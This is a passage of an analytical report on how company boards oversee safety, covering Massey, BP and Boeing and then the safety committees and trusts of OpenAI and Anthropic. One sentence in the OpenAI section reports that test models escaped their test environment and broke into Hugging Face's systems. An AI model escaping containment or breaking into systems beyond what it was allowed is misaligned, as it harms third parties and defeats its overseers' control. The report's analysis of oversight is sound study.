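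Supporters, including Lowry and her colleagues, told the SEC that a board's expertise affects how well its company manages the risk. Opponents replied that directors oversee many technical risks without special training. They expected the rule to pressure companies to recruit from a small pool of candidates, and one warned that companies might pay for a director with money they would otherwise spend on defences. Some thought hackers or foreign governments would target the named directors.

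In July 2023 the SEC voted three to two to adopt its wider cybersecurity rules without this requirement. It accepted that managers design and run most of the effective security processes, and that directors with broad skills in strategy and risk often oversee them well, as they do other complicated technical matters. It also doubted that the information would be material to investors in every company. Companies must still describe how the board oversees cybersecurity risk.

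The SEC based its decision on what it judged investors need, and did not test whether experts prevent breaches. It argued soundly that managers do most of the work, but that doesn't show whether a board can tell good management from a reassuring presentation. Researchers may also have lost a chance to study what happens when a rule pushes companies to appoint security experts, as section 407 apparently did with financial experts.

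### Recalls and workplace injuries

A recall is a clear safety decision with a known date, and companies have some discretion over it. Officials told the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, that the Food and Drug Administration cannot make manufacturers follow its recommendations on how to carry out certain medical device recalls.

There is little evidence on boards, and one large study concerns directors' sex rather than their expertise. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions*, by Wowak and three colleagues, covers 4,271 recalls by 92 medical companies between 2002 and 2013. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Female directors are quicker to recall dangerous medical products, study shows*, boards with women on them announced the most serious recalls 28 days sooner than all-male boards, a 35% reduction, which implies about 52 days instead of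 80.

Post, Ketchen and colleagues (2020), in *Adding women to corporate boards improves decisions about medical product safety*, also found that a single woman made no difference to the timing of these recalls, and that boards acted faster only when they had at least two. If this is because one unusual voice is easy to ignore, a lone specialist may face the same difficulty. But these companies also chose their own boards, so other differences between the companies may explain the result. A lone engineer can also claim an authority on technical questions that being a woman does not in itself provide.

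Technical knowledge might even delay a recall. Ball, Shah and Donohue found that managers at medical device companies often hesitated to recall a product until they understood the root cause of the defect, according to 24x7 Magazine. Shah said most of these managers were very technically oriented and wanted to know why. An engineer on the board could well hesitate for the same reason. Patients are at risk from a faulty heart valve whether or not anyone knows why it fails, so the company may need to recall it first and investigate afterwards.

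None of these studies measured injuries to workers, and the deadliest accidents are especially hard to study because they are rare. If a hazardous company has a 1% chance of a fatal explosion each year, and an engineer on the board cuts that risk by a quarter, the expected number of explosions per 1,000 company-years is 7.5 with an engineer and 10 without. Chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small. A study would need about 22,000 company-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Cuts and falls are common enough to count, but they often have different causes from explosions.

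### Expert, committee or management?

In all three fields, the mere presence of an expert has the weakest support. A survey of English board chairs by Jha and colleagues suggests that even expertise combined with attention may not be enough. The 132 chairs who replied, out of 171, knew more about quality of care than American chairs and spent a larger share of their time on it. Yet the link between a board's engagement and its hospital's results was generally weaker in England, perhaps because most English boards had already done the things that matter most. But chairs in both countries greatly overestimated how good their hospitals were, so the English chairs' extra knowledge had not given them an accurate picture of their hospitals.

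Committees seem more useful when they regularly see results. According to AHRQ, the American agency for research on health care quality, a survey by Jiang and colleagues found that hospitals did better if one board committee dealt only with quality, and better still if the chief medical officer sat on it. *Implementation of hospital governing boards*, a study of Ethiopian hospitals, found that those whose boards reviewed performance at least quarterly met more management standards. Hospitals whose boards read patients' complaints also met more standards, and their patients reported better experiences. Hospitals whose directors knew about business and finance met more standards too, which suggests that specialists in the hazard aren't the only people who can make a committee effective.

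Management practice is closest to the harm, and Tsai and colleagues linked it directly to the quality of care. In data security, Haislip and colleagues found fewer reported breaches at companies whose chief financial officer had expertise in information technology, but more at those whose chief executive had it. Ball and colleagues observed managers hesitating over recalls before any director had a say. To reduce harm, a board therefore has to change what managers measure and do, and a committee that regularly receives data seems more dependable for this than an expert alone.

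A technical expert probably adds more to a board when safety results are hard to interpret. A director with no medical training can see that a hospital's death rate is above the national average and ask why. But the same director can't tell whether a year without a reported breach means that a company's defences are strong or that nobody has noticed the intruder. Someone who has run a security team would ask how the company looks for intruders and when it last tested whether it could find one. Twenty years without an explosion at a refinery is similarly hard to interpret, because a dangerous plant could have the same record by luck.

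## Why did board oversight fail before the Massey, BP and Boeing disasters?

Massey Energy, one of the largest coal producers in the United States, had a reassuring safety record too. According to *Definitive Additional Materials*, its 2010 slides for shareholders, Massey lost less time to accidents than the industry average in 17 of the previous 19 years. But on April 5, 2010, an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners, making it the deadliest American mining accident in 40 years.

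Massey's board had a safety committee that included a mining engineer. BP's board also had a safety committee, with an independent expert reporting to it, when an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people about two weeks after the Massey mine explosion. Several Boeing directors knew the aviation industry well, but the board had no committee for aircraft safety before two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

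### Massey's safety committee

Massey Energy's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2010) lists nine directors, all of whom sat on the safety committee except Don Blankenship, the chair and chief executive. James Crawford, who led the committee, had run another coal company for fifteen years. Stanley Suboleski had a doctorate in mining engineering and had spent three years on the federal commission that rules on disputed mine-safety penalties. Massey also credited Richard Gabrys, a retired accountant, with "extensive safety and public policy expertise", citing his service on the boards of an art museum, a crime-prevention group and a chamber of commerce.

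Suboleski had been Massey's interim chief operating officer until 2003, and the company still paid him for occasional consulting, though the board classed him as independent. Another committee member, Baxter Phillips, was Massey's president and worked for Blankenship. Both men had reasons to stay on good terms with the chief executive, though this doesn't prove that either held back.

The committee took on responsibility for safety in about February 2006, after a fire at another Massey mine killed two people, according to *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2010), a letter to shareholders from CtW Investment Group, which works with union pension funds. In 2008 Massey settled a shareholders' lawsuit over its safety record by giving the committee many more duties, including reporting to the full board every quarter on whether the company was obeying mine-safety law.

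### What Massey's directors knew

The most detailed account of the board's conduct is Strine (2011), *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*. Leo Strine, the Delaware judge who had to decide whether to block Massey's sale to a competitor after the explosion, found that the directors knew violations were rising sharply. They attributed the rise to stricter enforcement across the industry, and some of the other figures they saw were encouraging. The table combines figures from his ruling, the investors' letter and Massey's slides.

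| Measure | Massey's record |
|---|---|
| Time lost to injuries, whole company | Better than the industry average in 17 of 19 years |
| Violations per day of inspection, whole company, 2009 | 0.92, slightly below the industry average |
| Safety citations and orders, whole company, 2009 | 10,653, up from 4,698 in 2005 |
| Orders to withdraw miners over repeated serious violations, Upper Big Branch, 2009 | 48, nearly 19 times the national rate |

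A director who looked only at the first two rows would have seen an ordinary coal company. But most injuries that keep miners off work have little to do with explosions. The number of violations per inspection day can also stay flat while a company gets worse. If inspectors worried about a mine go from 100 days of inspections one year to 200 the next, and find 200 violations instead of 100, the rate doesn't change. The rate also counts a trivial violation the same as a failed ventilation system.

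The directors' explanation was probably right in part, but it doesn't account for the whole increase. CtW Investment Group calculated that the average number of citations per American mine rose by 18% between 2005 and 2009. Massey's total more than doubled in those years, while its coal production fell by 10%. The withdrawal orders are even harder to explain this way, because inspectors issue them when an operator knew, or should have known, about a serious hazard. Someone who had served on the mine-safety commission would have understood that 48 orders in a year meant inspectors had repeatedly found such hazards.

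Management often filters what a board hears, but Massey's directors had plenty of bad news and a reason to discount it. Bobby Inman, the lead independent director and a retired admiral, agreed with Blankenship that the federal mine-safety agency sided with the unions and was singling out Massey's non-union mines. A director who believes this can take each new citation as further evidence of the agency's bias rather than as a safety warning, however many violations inspectors find.

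### What Massey's board could have ordered

A team led by Davitt McAteer, a former head of the federal mine-safety agency, investigated the explosion for West Virginia. It concluded that Massey could have prevented the explosion, and blamed a culture "in which wrongdoing became acceptable", according to PBS's *Report on Mine Disaster Blames a Corporate Culture That Overlooked Safety* (2011). Three basic protections had failed. Poor ventilation let methane build up, badly maintained water sprays did not put out the first flames, and miners had not spread enough crushed limestone, which stops coal dust from igniting and carrying an explosion through the tunnels. After the explosion, about 79% of 1,803 dust samples from the mine did not meet federal rules.

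McAteer's team thought that a mine of this size could justify having two people spread limestone full-time on at least two shifts a day. Massey had only two people, who did it part-time with faulty equipment. Boards don't schedule this work, but Massey's directors could have hired engineers to test the dust at every mine and report directly to the committee. They could also have told management to close any section with repeated withdrawal orders until an outsider had checked it.

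Massey rejected the findings and blamed the explosion on a "massive inundation" of natural gas, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Massey Disputes Critical State Report* (2011). If true, this would make the board's failings less important. Strine also thought the precise cause might never be certain. But federal investigators later agreed with McAteer on the main points, and limestone and ventilation matter wherever the gas comes from.

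The board also controlled the chief executive's pay. Blankenship's bonus for 2009 included up to $900,000 for coal production and up to $225,000 for reducing the rate of injuries that led to missed work, according to CtW Investment Group. A 2% reduction was enough for the full $225,000, and Massey reported a 13.9% reduction. No part of the bonus depended on violations of mine-safety law, so he received the maximum for safety in a year of record violations. Crawford, who chaired the safety committee, also sat on the committee that set executives' pay. He could have proposed tying the bonus to violations, and only other directors would have needed to agree.

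An earlier episode at Upper Big Branch shows that managers could reduce violations under pressure. In December 2007 the federal agency warned that the mine's serious violations might bring tougher supervision. The mine quickly cut its violation rate by more than 30% and avoided the extra supervision, but the rate then rose again. The episode is weaker evidence that managers would have responded to pressure from the board, which had never threatened them with anything comparable.

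The board's greatest power was to replace Blankenship. Two directors from a hedge fund had resigned in June 2007 with a letter that criticised the others for their "misguided insistence" on keeping him and for his combative approach to regulators. The clearest protest on Massey's board therefore came from financiers, while the directors with mining experience stayed. Inman had talked to Blankenship about retirement as early as two years before the explosion, but broke off the talks after it to avoid signalling a lack of confidence in him.

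Massey's independent directors had the power to overrule Blankenship but had not used it over safety. They did act in the autumn of 2010, when the company's reputation was threatening its value. They met without him, left him off the committee that would consider a sale, and told a potential buyer that the decision was theirs. He retired that December, and in 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to violate mine-safety standards, a misdemeanour.

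### BP's expert on refineries

BP's board had an ethics and environment committee, chaired by a physicist, when the company's Texas City refinery exploded on March 23, 2005, killing 15 workers and injuring about 180. The Chemical Safety Board, a US agency that investigates industrial accidents, told BP's directors to commission an independent panel on how the company oversaw safety at its North American refineries. The agency later found that no member of BP's board had been responsible for checking how well the company prevented major accidents.

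James Baker, a former US secretary of state, led the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007). Its members included Nancy Leveson, an engineer known for her work on system safety, and Skip Bowman, a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. The panel concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of good process safety, CBS News reported. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and leaks. At Texas City, workers had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which hard hats and handrails could not have prevented. Two years after the panel's report, Massey's board was still paying Blankenship for a lower injury rate.

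In May 2007 BP appointed Duane Wilson, a panel member and retired vice president of the oil company ConocoPhillips, to monitor how it carried out the panel's recommendations (BP, 2007). He would report to the chair of the board's safety committee, which would publish his assessment, according to PI Process Instrumentation's *BP Names Ind. Expert to Review Safety Systems*. This gave the directors a source of information outside management. The panel had asked for at least five years of such monitoring.

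But BP limited Wilson's task to its five US refineries, so he had no role at the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, which the Deepwater Horizon was drilling when it exploded on April 20, 2010. The narrow scope originated with the CSB, which had asked for a panel on refineries because BP's accidents had happened there. BP's board could have set a wider scope. Its safety committee covered the whole company, and one member, Cynthia Carroll, had started her career as a petroleum geologist.

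It is hard to know whether a drilling expert on BP's board would have prevented the blowout. A few hours before it, the crew misread a pressure test that showed the well was not sealed, and no board could have caught that error in time. But the presidential commission on the spill traced most of the mistakes to management failures. For example, BP had no adequate way to assess the risk of late changes to the well's design. An expert with access to the drilling division could have noticed this weakness months earlier.

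Injury figures were falsely reassuring offshore as well. On the day of the explosion, executives from BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, were on board partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that caused anyone to miss work.

BP later made changes that closely matched what had been missing. Bowman joined its board in November 2010, and in 2012 the company appointed an independent expert to monitor safety improvements in drilling. CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2016), which closed one of the agency's recommendations to the board, records that BP had added several directors with experience relevant to process safety. It also describes a system for the committee to review leading indicators, such as overdue inspections, and lagging ones, such as leaks. The CSB has now closed 25 of the 26 recommendations it made after Texas City, four of which were addressed to BP's board.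 This means that BP and others did roughly what the agency asked, but it is harder to verify whether their plants are safer.

### Boeing before the crashes

Several of Boeing's directors had experience in aviation. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, was an aerospace engineer. David Calhoun, the lead independent director, had run General Electric's aircraft-engine business, and Lawrence Kellner had run Continental Airlines. But no board committee was responsible for overseeing aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk in general, and its work was mainly financial.

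On October 29, 2018, a 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. New flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Shareholders later obtained internal documents and sued Boeing's directors. They alleged that the board held its first call about the crash more than three weeks later and made it optional, that chief executive Dennis Muilenburg assured directors the aircraft was safe, and that in February 2019 the board put off any investigation of its own. On March 10, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after the same software activated, killing 157 people.

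After the first crash, Boeing's board could have asked to see the software's safety analysis, hired outside engineers to review it, or pressed management to stop flights until the company had a fix. A director who had run an engine business or an airline was well placed to ask why one faulty sensor could bring down an airliner. But no agenda item required anyone to ask, and engineers had no routine way to tell the directors about it. The directors may have used their aviation experience to judge orders and production rates instead.

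### What the law asks directors to attempt

The shareholders relied on the oversight duty, also called the Caremark duty after a 1996 case, which requires directors of Delaware companies to try in good faith to monitor the company's central risks. Directors can breach it by making no attempt to set up a system for reporting risks to the board, or by setting one up and deliberately ignoring its reports. In either case, they must have known they were not doing their job. Strine quotes the original Caremark ruling, which called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on.

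Delaware's Supreme Court made such a claim easier to bring in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The ice cream maker Blue Bell had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received positive tests for the bacteria over several years. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to report problems. The company replied that it followed food regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The court held that this was not enough because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors had to try to set up their own system for monitoring it.

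In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn, a judge in Delaware's Court of Chancery, applied the same reasoning to Boeing and let the claims against its directors proceed. She found that the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of breach, claiming that the board had no system for monitoring aircraft safety and that it ignored the warning from the first crash. Managers' occasional remarks about safety did not count as a system, because the board had not asked for them and management chose when to make them. As is usual at this stage of a case, the judge assumed that the allegations were true, and the case never reached a trial that would have tested them.

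In both rulings, the courts examined what directors attempted and paid little attention to how well it worked. Suppose one chemical company's board reads inspection reports every month and pays for independent tests, but a flaw that no test could have found causes an explosion. Another company's board never discusses safety and, by luck, has no accident. Judging directors by results would punish the first board but not the second. Strine adds that directors would avoid worthwhile risks if they might lose their own savings whenever an honest business decision turned out badly. If Massey's directors had tried in good faith to run lawful, safe mines and failed, the claims against them would have failed too.

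In practice, though, which boards end up in court still depends on results. *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) describes the ruling as one of a series that followed a "corporate trauma" over product safety. The lucky board in the example has caused its company no loss, so its shareholders have nothing to recover. The law therefore punishes a lack of effort only when a disaster follows, which makes it a weaker incentive than it first appears, since most careless boards never have a disaster.

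Another weakness is that boards can easily appear to make an effort. A committee that meets every quarter and keeps good minutes protects its members in court whether or not it improves safety. The law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) concluded from the Boeing ruling that boards should oversee safety and document that oversight in a form they can show to shareholders who demand records. It suggested that the documentation might be even more important for litigation than the oversight itself.

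Massey's board had such a committee. But Strine thought the shareholders had made a plausible case that the directors had only gone through the motions of oversight, because a company with criminal convictions kept breaking the law under the same chief executive. He thought the claims would probably have survived a motion to dismiss but would have been hard to prove. No court ever decided whether they were true. Potter Anderson's *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative and Class Action Litig* (2017) explains that the Court of Chancery eventually dismissed the case because the plaintiffs lost the right to sue on Massey's behalf when the sale closed.

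The duty also protects shareholders rather than the people in danger. Any damages go to the company, and a dead miner's family must bring a separate claim. This matters most when the two groups' interests conflict, such as when a company is too small to pay for the harm it might cause. Strine did insist that directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, even for profit, so a mine-safety rule binds the board whatever shareholders would prefer. Where no such rule exists, the duty gives outsiders much less protection.

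### Boeing after the crashes

Boeing's board began to change before the court ruled. It set up a temporary safety review in April 2019 and a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee that August, under a retired admiral who had served on nuclear submarines. It dismissed Muilenburg in December and replaced him with Calhoun. In November 2021 the directors agreed to settle the lawsuit for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing.

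The settlement also required Boeing to add a director with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety within a year, and to keep at least three such directors. It had to appoint an ombudsperson to hear employees' safety concerns. The definition of expertise was broad enough that Calhoun and Kellner, who were both directors during the two crashes, would arguably have met it. By 2024 the board also included David Joyce, who had run General Electric's aviation business after Calhoun's time there, and Stayce Harris, a retired air force general and former airline pilot.

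On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that Boeing workers had removed the panel to repair rivets and that the four bolts that secured it were missing when the aircraft left the factory. In 2025 the agency blamed Boeing for failing to give workers the training, guidance and supervision they needed to consistently follow its procedure for removing parts. It also criticised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, for ineffective supervision.

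After the crashes, Congress ordered a separate panel of experts to review Boeing's safety culture. The panel published its review in February 2024, more than four years after the board had created its safety committee. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees over safety, and doubted that employees could raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

These findings show that the new committee and directors had not fixed the factory's problems, although the accident might have been worse or come sooner without them. The two reviews concentrated on managers, workers and the regulator, so they don't establish whether the safety committee had asked the right questions and received poor answers. A committee created after a software failure could easily have overlooked a problem like the missing bolts. BP had sent an expert to its refineries before a well blew out, and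 Boeing had similarly paid particular attention to aircraft design before its next serious failure, which came from the production line. But the Boeing committee's mandate was broad enough to cover both design and production, while the BP expert's did not extend to wells.

### Why disasters are a biased sample

These three boards are well known because their companies had disasters, so they are a poor guide to how boards usually perform. Suppose 800 of 1,000 hazardous companies have a board safety committee, and that a committee cuts the chance of a disaster over some period from 2% to 1%. We would expect eight disasters at the companies with committees and four at the other 200. Someone who read only the twelve inquiry reports would find a safety committee in two-thirds of them and might conclude that committees are useless, even though they halve the risk.

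Inquiries also make warnings look clearer than they were. Investigators start from the disaster and work back to the warning signs, but similar signs may be common at companies where nothing happens. CtW Investment Group noted that three other Massey mines had received more citations for serious violations than Upper Big Branch, and none of them had exploded. A director who knew about every citation might have sent inspectors to one of those three first.

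This objection is strongest against claims about how often boards fail, or how much a committee or an expert reduces risk. It is weaker against findings about what a particular board knew and did. Massey's board alone is enough to refute the idea that a mining engineer on a safety committee guarantees effective oversight, even if many similar committees worked well. Some of the evidence also comes from comparisons with places where no disaster occurred. Because inspectors visit every mine, investigators could calculate that withdrawal orders at Upper Big Branch were nearly 19 times the national rate. The expert panel on Boeing started work in 2023, before the door panel blew out, so it did not begin as an investigation of that accident.

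Prevented disasters don't lead to inquiries, so the bias probably makes experts look less effective than they are. But these successes aren't recorded, so we can't assume there are many. Withdrawal orders might provide a better test because they are far more common than explosions. Researchers could study whether coal companies received fewer orders after appointing a mining engineer to their boards. This would let them include all the companies that never had a disaster, though they would still need to account for selection effects.

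## What power do the boards of AI companies hold over safety decisions?

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of OpenAI's board can now order the company to hold back a model. OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, before its products had caused any disaster comparable to the two crashes that preceded Boeing's board committee for aircraft safety. At the other leading AI developers, executives generally decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and directors have only a board's usual powers over those executives. At Anthropic, an outside trust elects some of the directors.

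### How OpenAI decides whether to release a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that might cause severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A decision to release such a model has four stages.

1. Staff test the model and report on its dangerous capabilities and the safeguards planned for it.
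2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the reports. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards.
3. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept any risk that remains.
4. The SSC can review that decision and demand reports from executives, and the board can reverse it.

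The people who know most about the tests work in the first two stages, where they can only advise. OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and chair, decides each year whether they stay, and can act without consulting the group. A member who often recommended delay might not get another term. Chinese independent directors who still needed reappointment dissented less than colleagues in their last term, and members of the advisory group have more at stake because their jobs also depend on the leadership.

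The framework also covers some decisions about training. If a model reaches what OpenAI calls a Critical capability, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human help, the company must stop developing it until it has specified suitable safeguards. Deciding whether a model has reached that level is partly a matter of judgement, and executives make the final decision unless the board steps in.

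### From an advisory group to an independent committee

The SSC began with much less power. When OpenAI (2024) announced it, it could only make recommendations to the full board. Six of its nine members worked for the company whose safety they were reviewing. They were the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the head of security. The other three were outside directors. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June.

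Altman and the employees left the committee that September. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Nakasone, Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), executives would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and the committee and full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with their concerns.

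These changes made the committee more independent, but they also removed the people who knew OpenAI's models best. Those employees could still brief the committee but no longer had a say in its decisions. The remaining outside directors had to judge technical reports, and only Kolter had a career in AI research.

In September 2026 the committee gained a second technical expert when the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed Paul Christiano. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center. He also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, and has evaluated advanced models for the US government. He understands both the technology and its dangers,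 which is rare among directors.

A second specialist may add more than an extra vote. If Kolter judges a set of tests inadequate, Christiano can check his reasoning, and the other members no longer have to choose between trusting one expert and trusting management. But the two may share blind spots, since both come from machine learning. Neither has spent his career running safety systems in a large industrial organisation, the kind of experience Boeing and BP looked for after their accidents.

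### The agreements with the attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. By 2024 it wanted a more conventional structure to make raising money easier. Because a charity's assets exist for the public's benefit, the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, reviewed the plan. The first version would have ended the nonprofit's control. The version they accepted in October 2025 kept the nonprofit in control and made the business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

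The conditions appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The most unusual one requires the PBC's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity.

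This rule addresses a problem that expertise alone cannot solve. In the earlier example of a chemical company, an engineer who considered only shareholders would vote against a worthwhile repair, because the neighbours would bear most of the damage from an explosion. Under OpenAI's rule, the engineer would consider the neighbours' losses instead of the shareholders' financial interests, so the engineer's accurate estimate would be a reason to approve the repair.

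The rule about the mission prevents directors from citing profit as a reason, but they could still reach the same decision for a different reason. A director might sincerely believe that OpenAI needs revenue to carry out its mission, or that a delay would help a less careful competitor. Similarly, the Preparedness Framework already allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI publicly admits the change, and that its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's.

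The agreements also confirm that the SSC can require mitigations, including halting a release, even if the model is below every risk threshold in OpenAI's rules. The thresholds cover only dangers that someone anticipated. If testers find strange behavior that no threshold describes, the committee can act without waiting for executives to revise the rules.

In O'Brien's *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025), Kolter said that the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had. The agreements also made that authority harder to take away. OpenAI must give both attorneys general advance notice of important changes in its governance. A court in San Francisco can settle disputes over the California agreement, which neither side can end alone. Before October 2025, the board could have weakened the committee it created without telling anyone outside the company.

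Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the deal was meant to give the committee a "pretty active role." The agreements leave unclear two things that partly determine how active the committee will be.

It is unclear which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions. Suppose OpenAI wants to release a model in March, ahead of a competitor, but its testers want four more weeks. If this is a safety decision, directors must disregard the revenue lost by waiting. If it is a decision about product timing, they may weigh that revenue against the public benefit. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it distinguishes the two. OpenAI also promised its Safety and Security Committee an effective right of approval over the public benefit corporation's safety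 and security actions, through a contract that isn't public.

It is also unclear whether the SSC can stop a training run. The agreements give it oversight of both the development and the deployment of models, but they most clearly specify its power to halt a release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was still testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Blocking a release cannot prevent harm that a model causes before anyone proposes to release it. The committee may be able to require other mitigations at that stage, or to withhold approval under the contract, but outsiders cannot tell how far either power extends.

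OpenAI has since moved towards stricter rules for training. In September 2026, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it should have structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Ideally, the documentation would become a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. This could give directors a specific document to approve or reject before training continues. OpenAI was still writing the framework for doing this when it published the paper.

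### Two boards with mostly the same directors

The OpenAI Foundation has full formal control of the PBC because it appoints every member of the PBC's board and can replace them at any time. But the two boards have mostly the same members. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of the company, the Foundation had 11 directors in October 2026, and all but Kolter and Christiano also sat on the PBC's board. Those two attend the PBC's meetings as non-voting observers.

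OpenAI's *Our structure* gives avoiding "fragmented governance" as one reason for the overlap. This reason has some merit, because directors who sit on both boards know the business they are supposed to control, whereas a separate nonprofit board might depend on the PBC for all its information. Two hostile boards could also block each other during an emergency. The law gives directors the same duty on safety in both roles, so in theory it shouldn't matter which board is meeting.

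The overlap between the boards leaves few people to notice if the PBC's board gets a safety decision wrong. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors would be reviewing a board they serve on. The SSC's independence also depends on those nine. A nonprofit has no shareholders to elect its board, so the Foundation's directors choose their own colleagues and assign them to committees. If the nine grew tired of Kolter's objections, they could outvote him and Christiano and appoint a different chair. Replacing him after a dispute would probably attract attention from regulators and the press, which may protect him better than his and Christiano's votes do.

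The agreements required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano's appointment met this condition about six weeks before the deadline. The two directors OpenAI had added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards.

Some directors also have business ties to the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and D'Angelo own shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which has a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. D'Angelo was one of the four members of the reorganised SSC. Vélez and Vince run companies that OpenAI presents on its website as customers, according to Not For Private Gain. A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, but its own board judges whether an outside interest could compromise a director. These ties don't show that anyone has put money ahead of safety, but several of the people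 who might have to delay a profitable model could have a personal reason not to.

The Foundation also has a financial interest. When the restructuring closed, it held 26% of the PBC, worth about $130 billion, which it can use for charitable work. A director with no personal stake might hesitate to harm the company's value because that would leave less money for medical research or other good causes. The rule about considering only the mission seems to bar directors from weighing this, since the Foundation is in this respect a shareholder like any other, but the temptation is harder to recognise when the money is for charity.

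### What OpenAI's committee gets to see

Kolter can attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees. He receives everything the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus any additional information they get about safety and security. Few outside experts have such broad access. It reduces the risk that the board will discuss safety under another heading without him. For example, a proposal to cut spending on testing might appear only in the budget.

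But these rights give him only what executives have already told the PBC's board. If executives leave out a failed test, he gets the same incomplete report as everyone else. Under the Preparedness Framework, the SSC can also require reports from executives directly, but its members must first suspect that there is something to ask for. A specialist should help most here, by noticing that a normal test is missing from the report.

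The SSC would find this easier with its own staff. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the PBC. Under the California agreement, the PBC must provide the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. The SSC could ask for five engineers to repeat important tests, but the nine directors who also sit on the PBC's board would have to support the request.

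OpenAI's safety teams also speak to the committee regularly, so what it learns depends on how freely they talk. In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the SSC and two other bodies that their dismissal from OpenAI's safety and alignment staff had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. The three have a personal interest in how people see the dismissals, and outsiders can't easily verify whether their former colleagues are afraid. Even so, a committee that hears mainly from employees would have good reason to check, for example by talking to engineers without their managers present.

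### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains that it must balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This leaves directors more freedom than OpenAI's rule does. They may delay a model at shareholders' expense, but they may also consider the financial cost of a delay.

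Unlike other AI companies, Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which it describes as an independent body of five members with no financial stake in the company. The trust can select and remove some of the company's directors, and the share it selects grows over time to a majority. Shareholders elect the rest. The trust also advises the board and executives.

The trust cannot stop a model's release itself; only the company can. If the trustees think a model due for release next week is dangerous, they can warn the chief executive and the board. If the directors disagree, the trustees can replace the ones they elected, but this is unlikely to change the board's vote within a week. The SSC can intervene in a single release much more directly. The trust has more influence over the company's long-term direction, because a majority of the board can dismiss the chief executive.

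When Anthropic announced Chris Liddell's appointment, it listed six directors: chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei, investor Yasmin Razavi, software entrepreneur Jay Kreps, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and Liddell, a former Microsoft finance chief. The trust later added Vas Narasimhan, a physician who runs the drug company Novartis. It had earlier chosen Kreps and Hastings, so it has chosen at least three of these seven directors, and four would be a majority.

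Dario Amodei has the deepest knowledge of the technology, but he is also the executive whom the board supervises. According to Anthropic, Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, in an industry where companies must satisfy regulators before they can sell a product. He therefore has experience with regulatory controls, but that does not make him a specialist in how AI systems fail.

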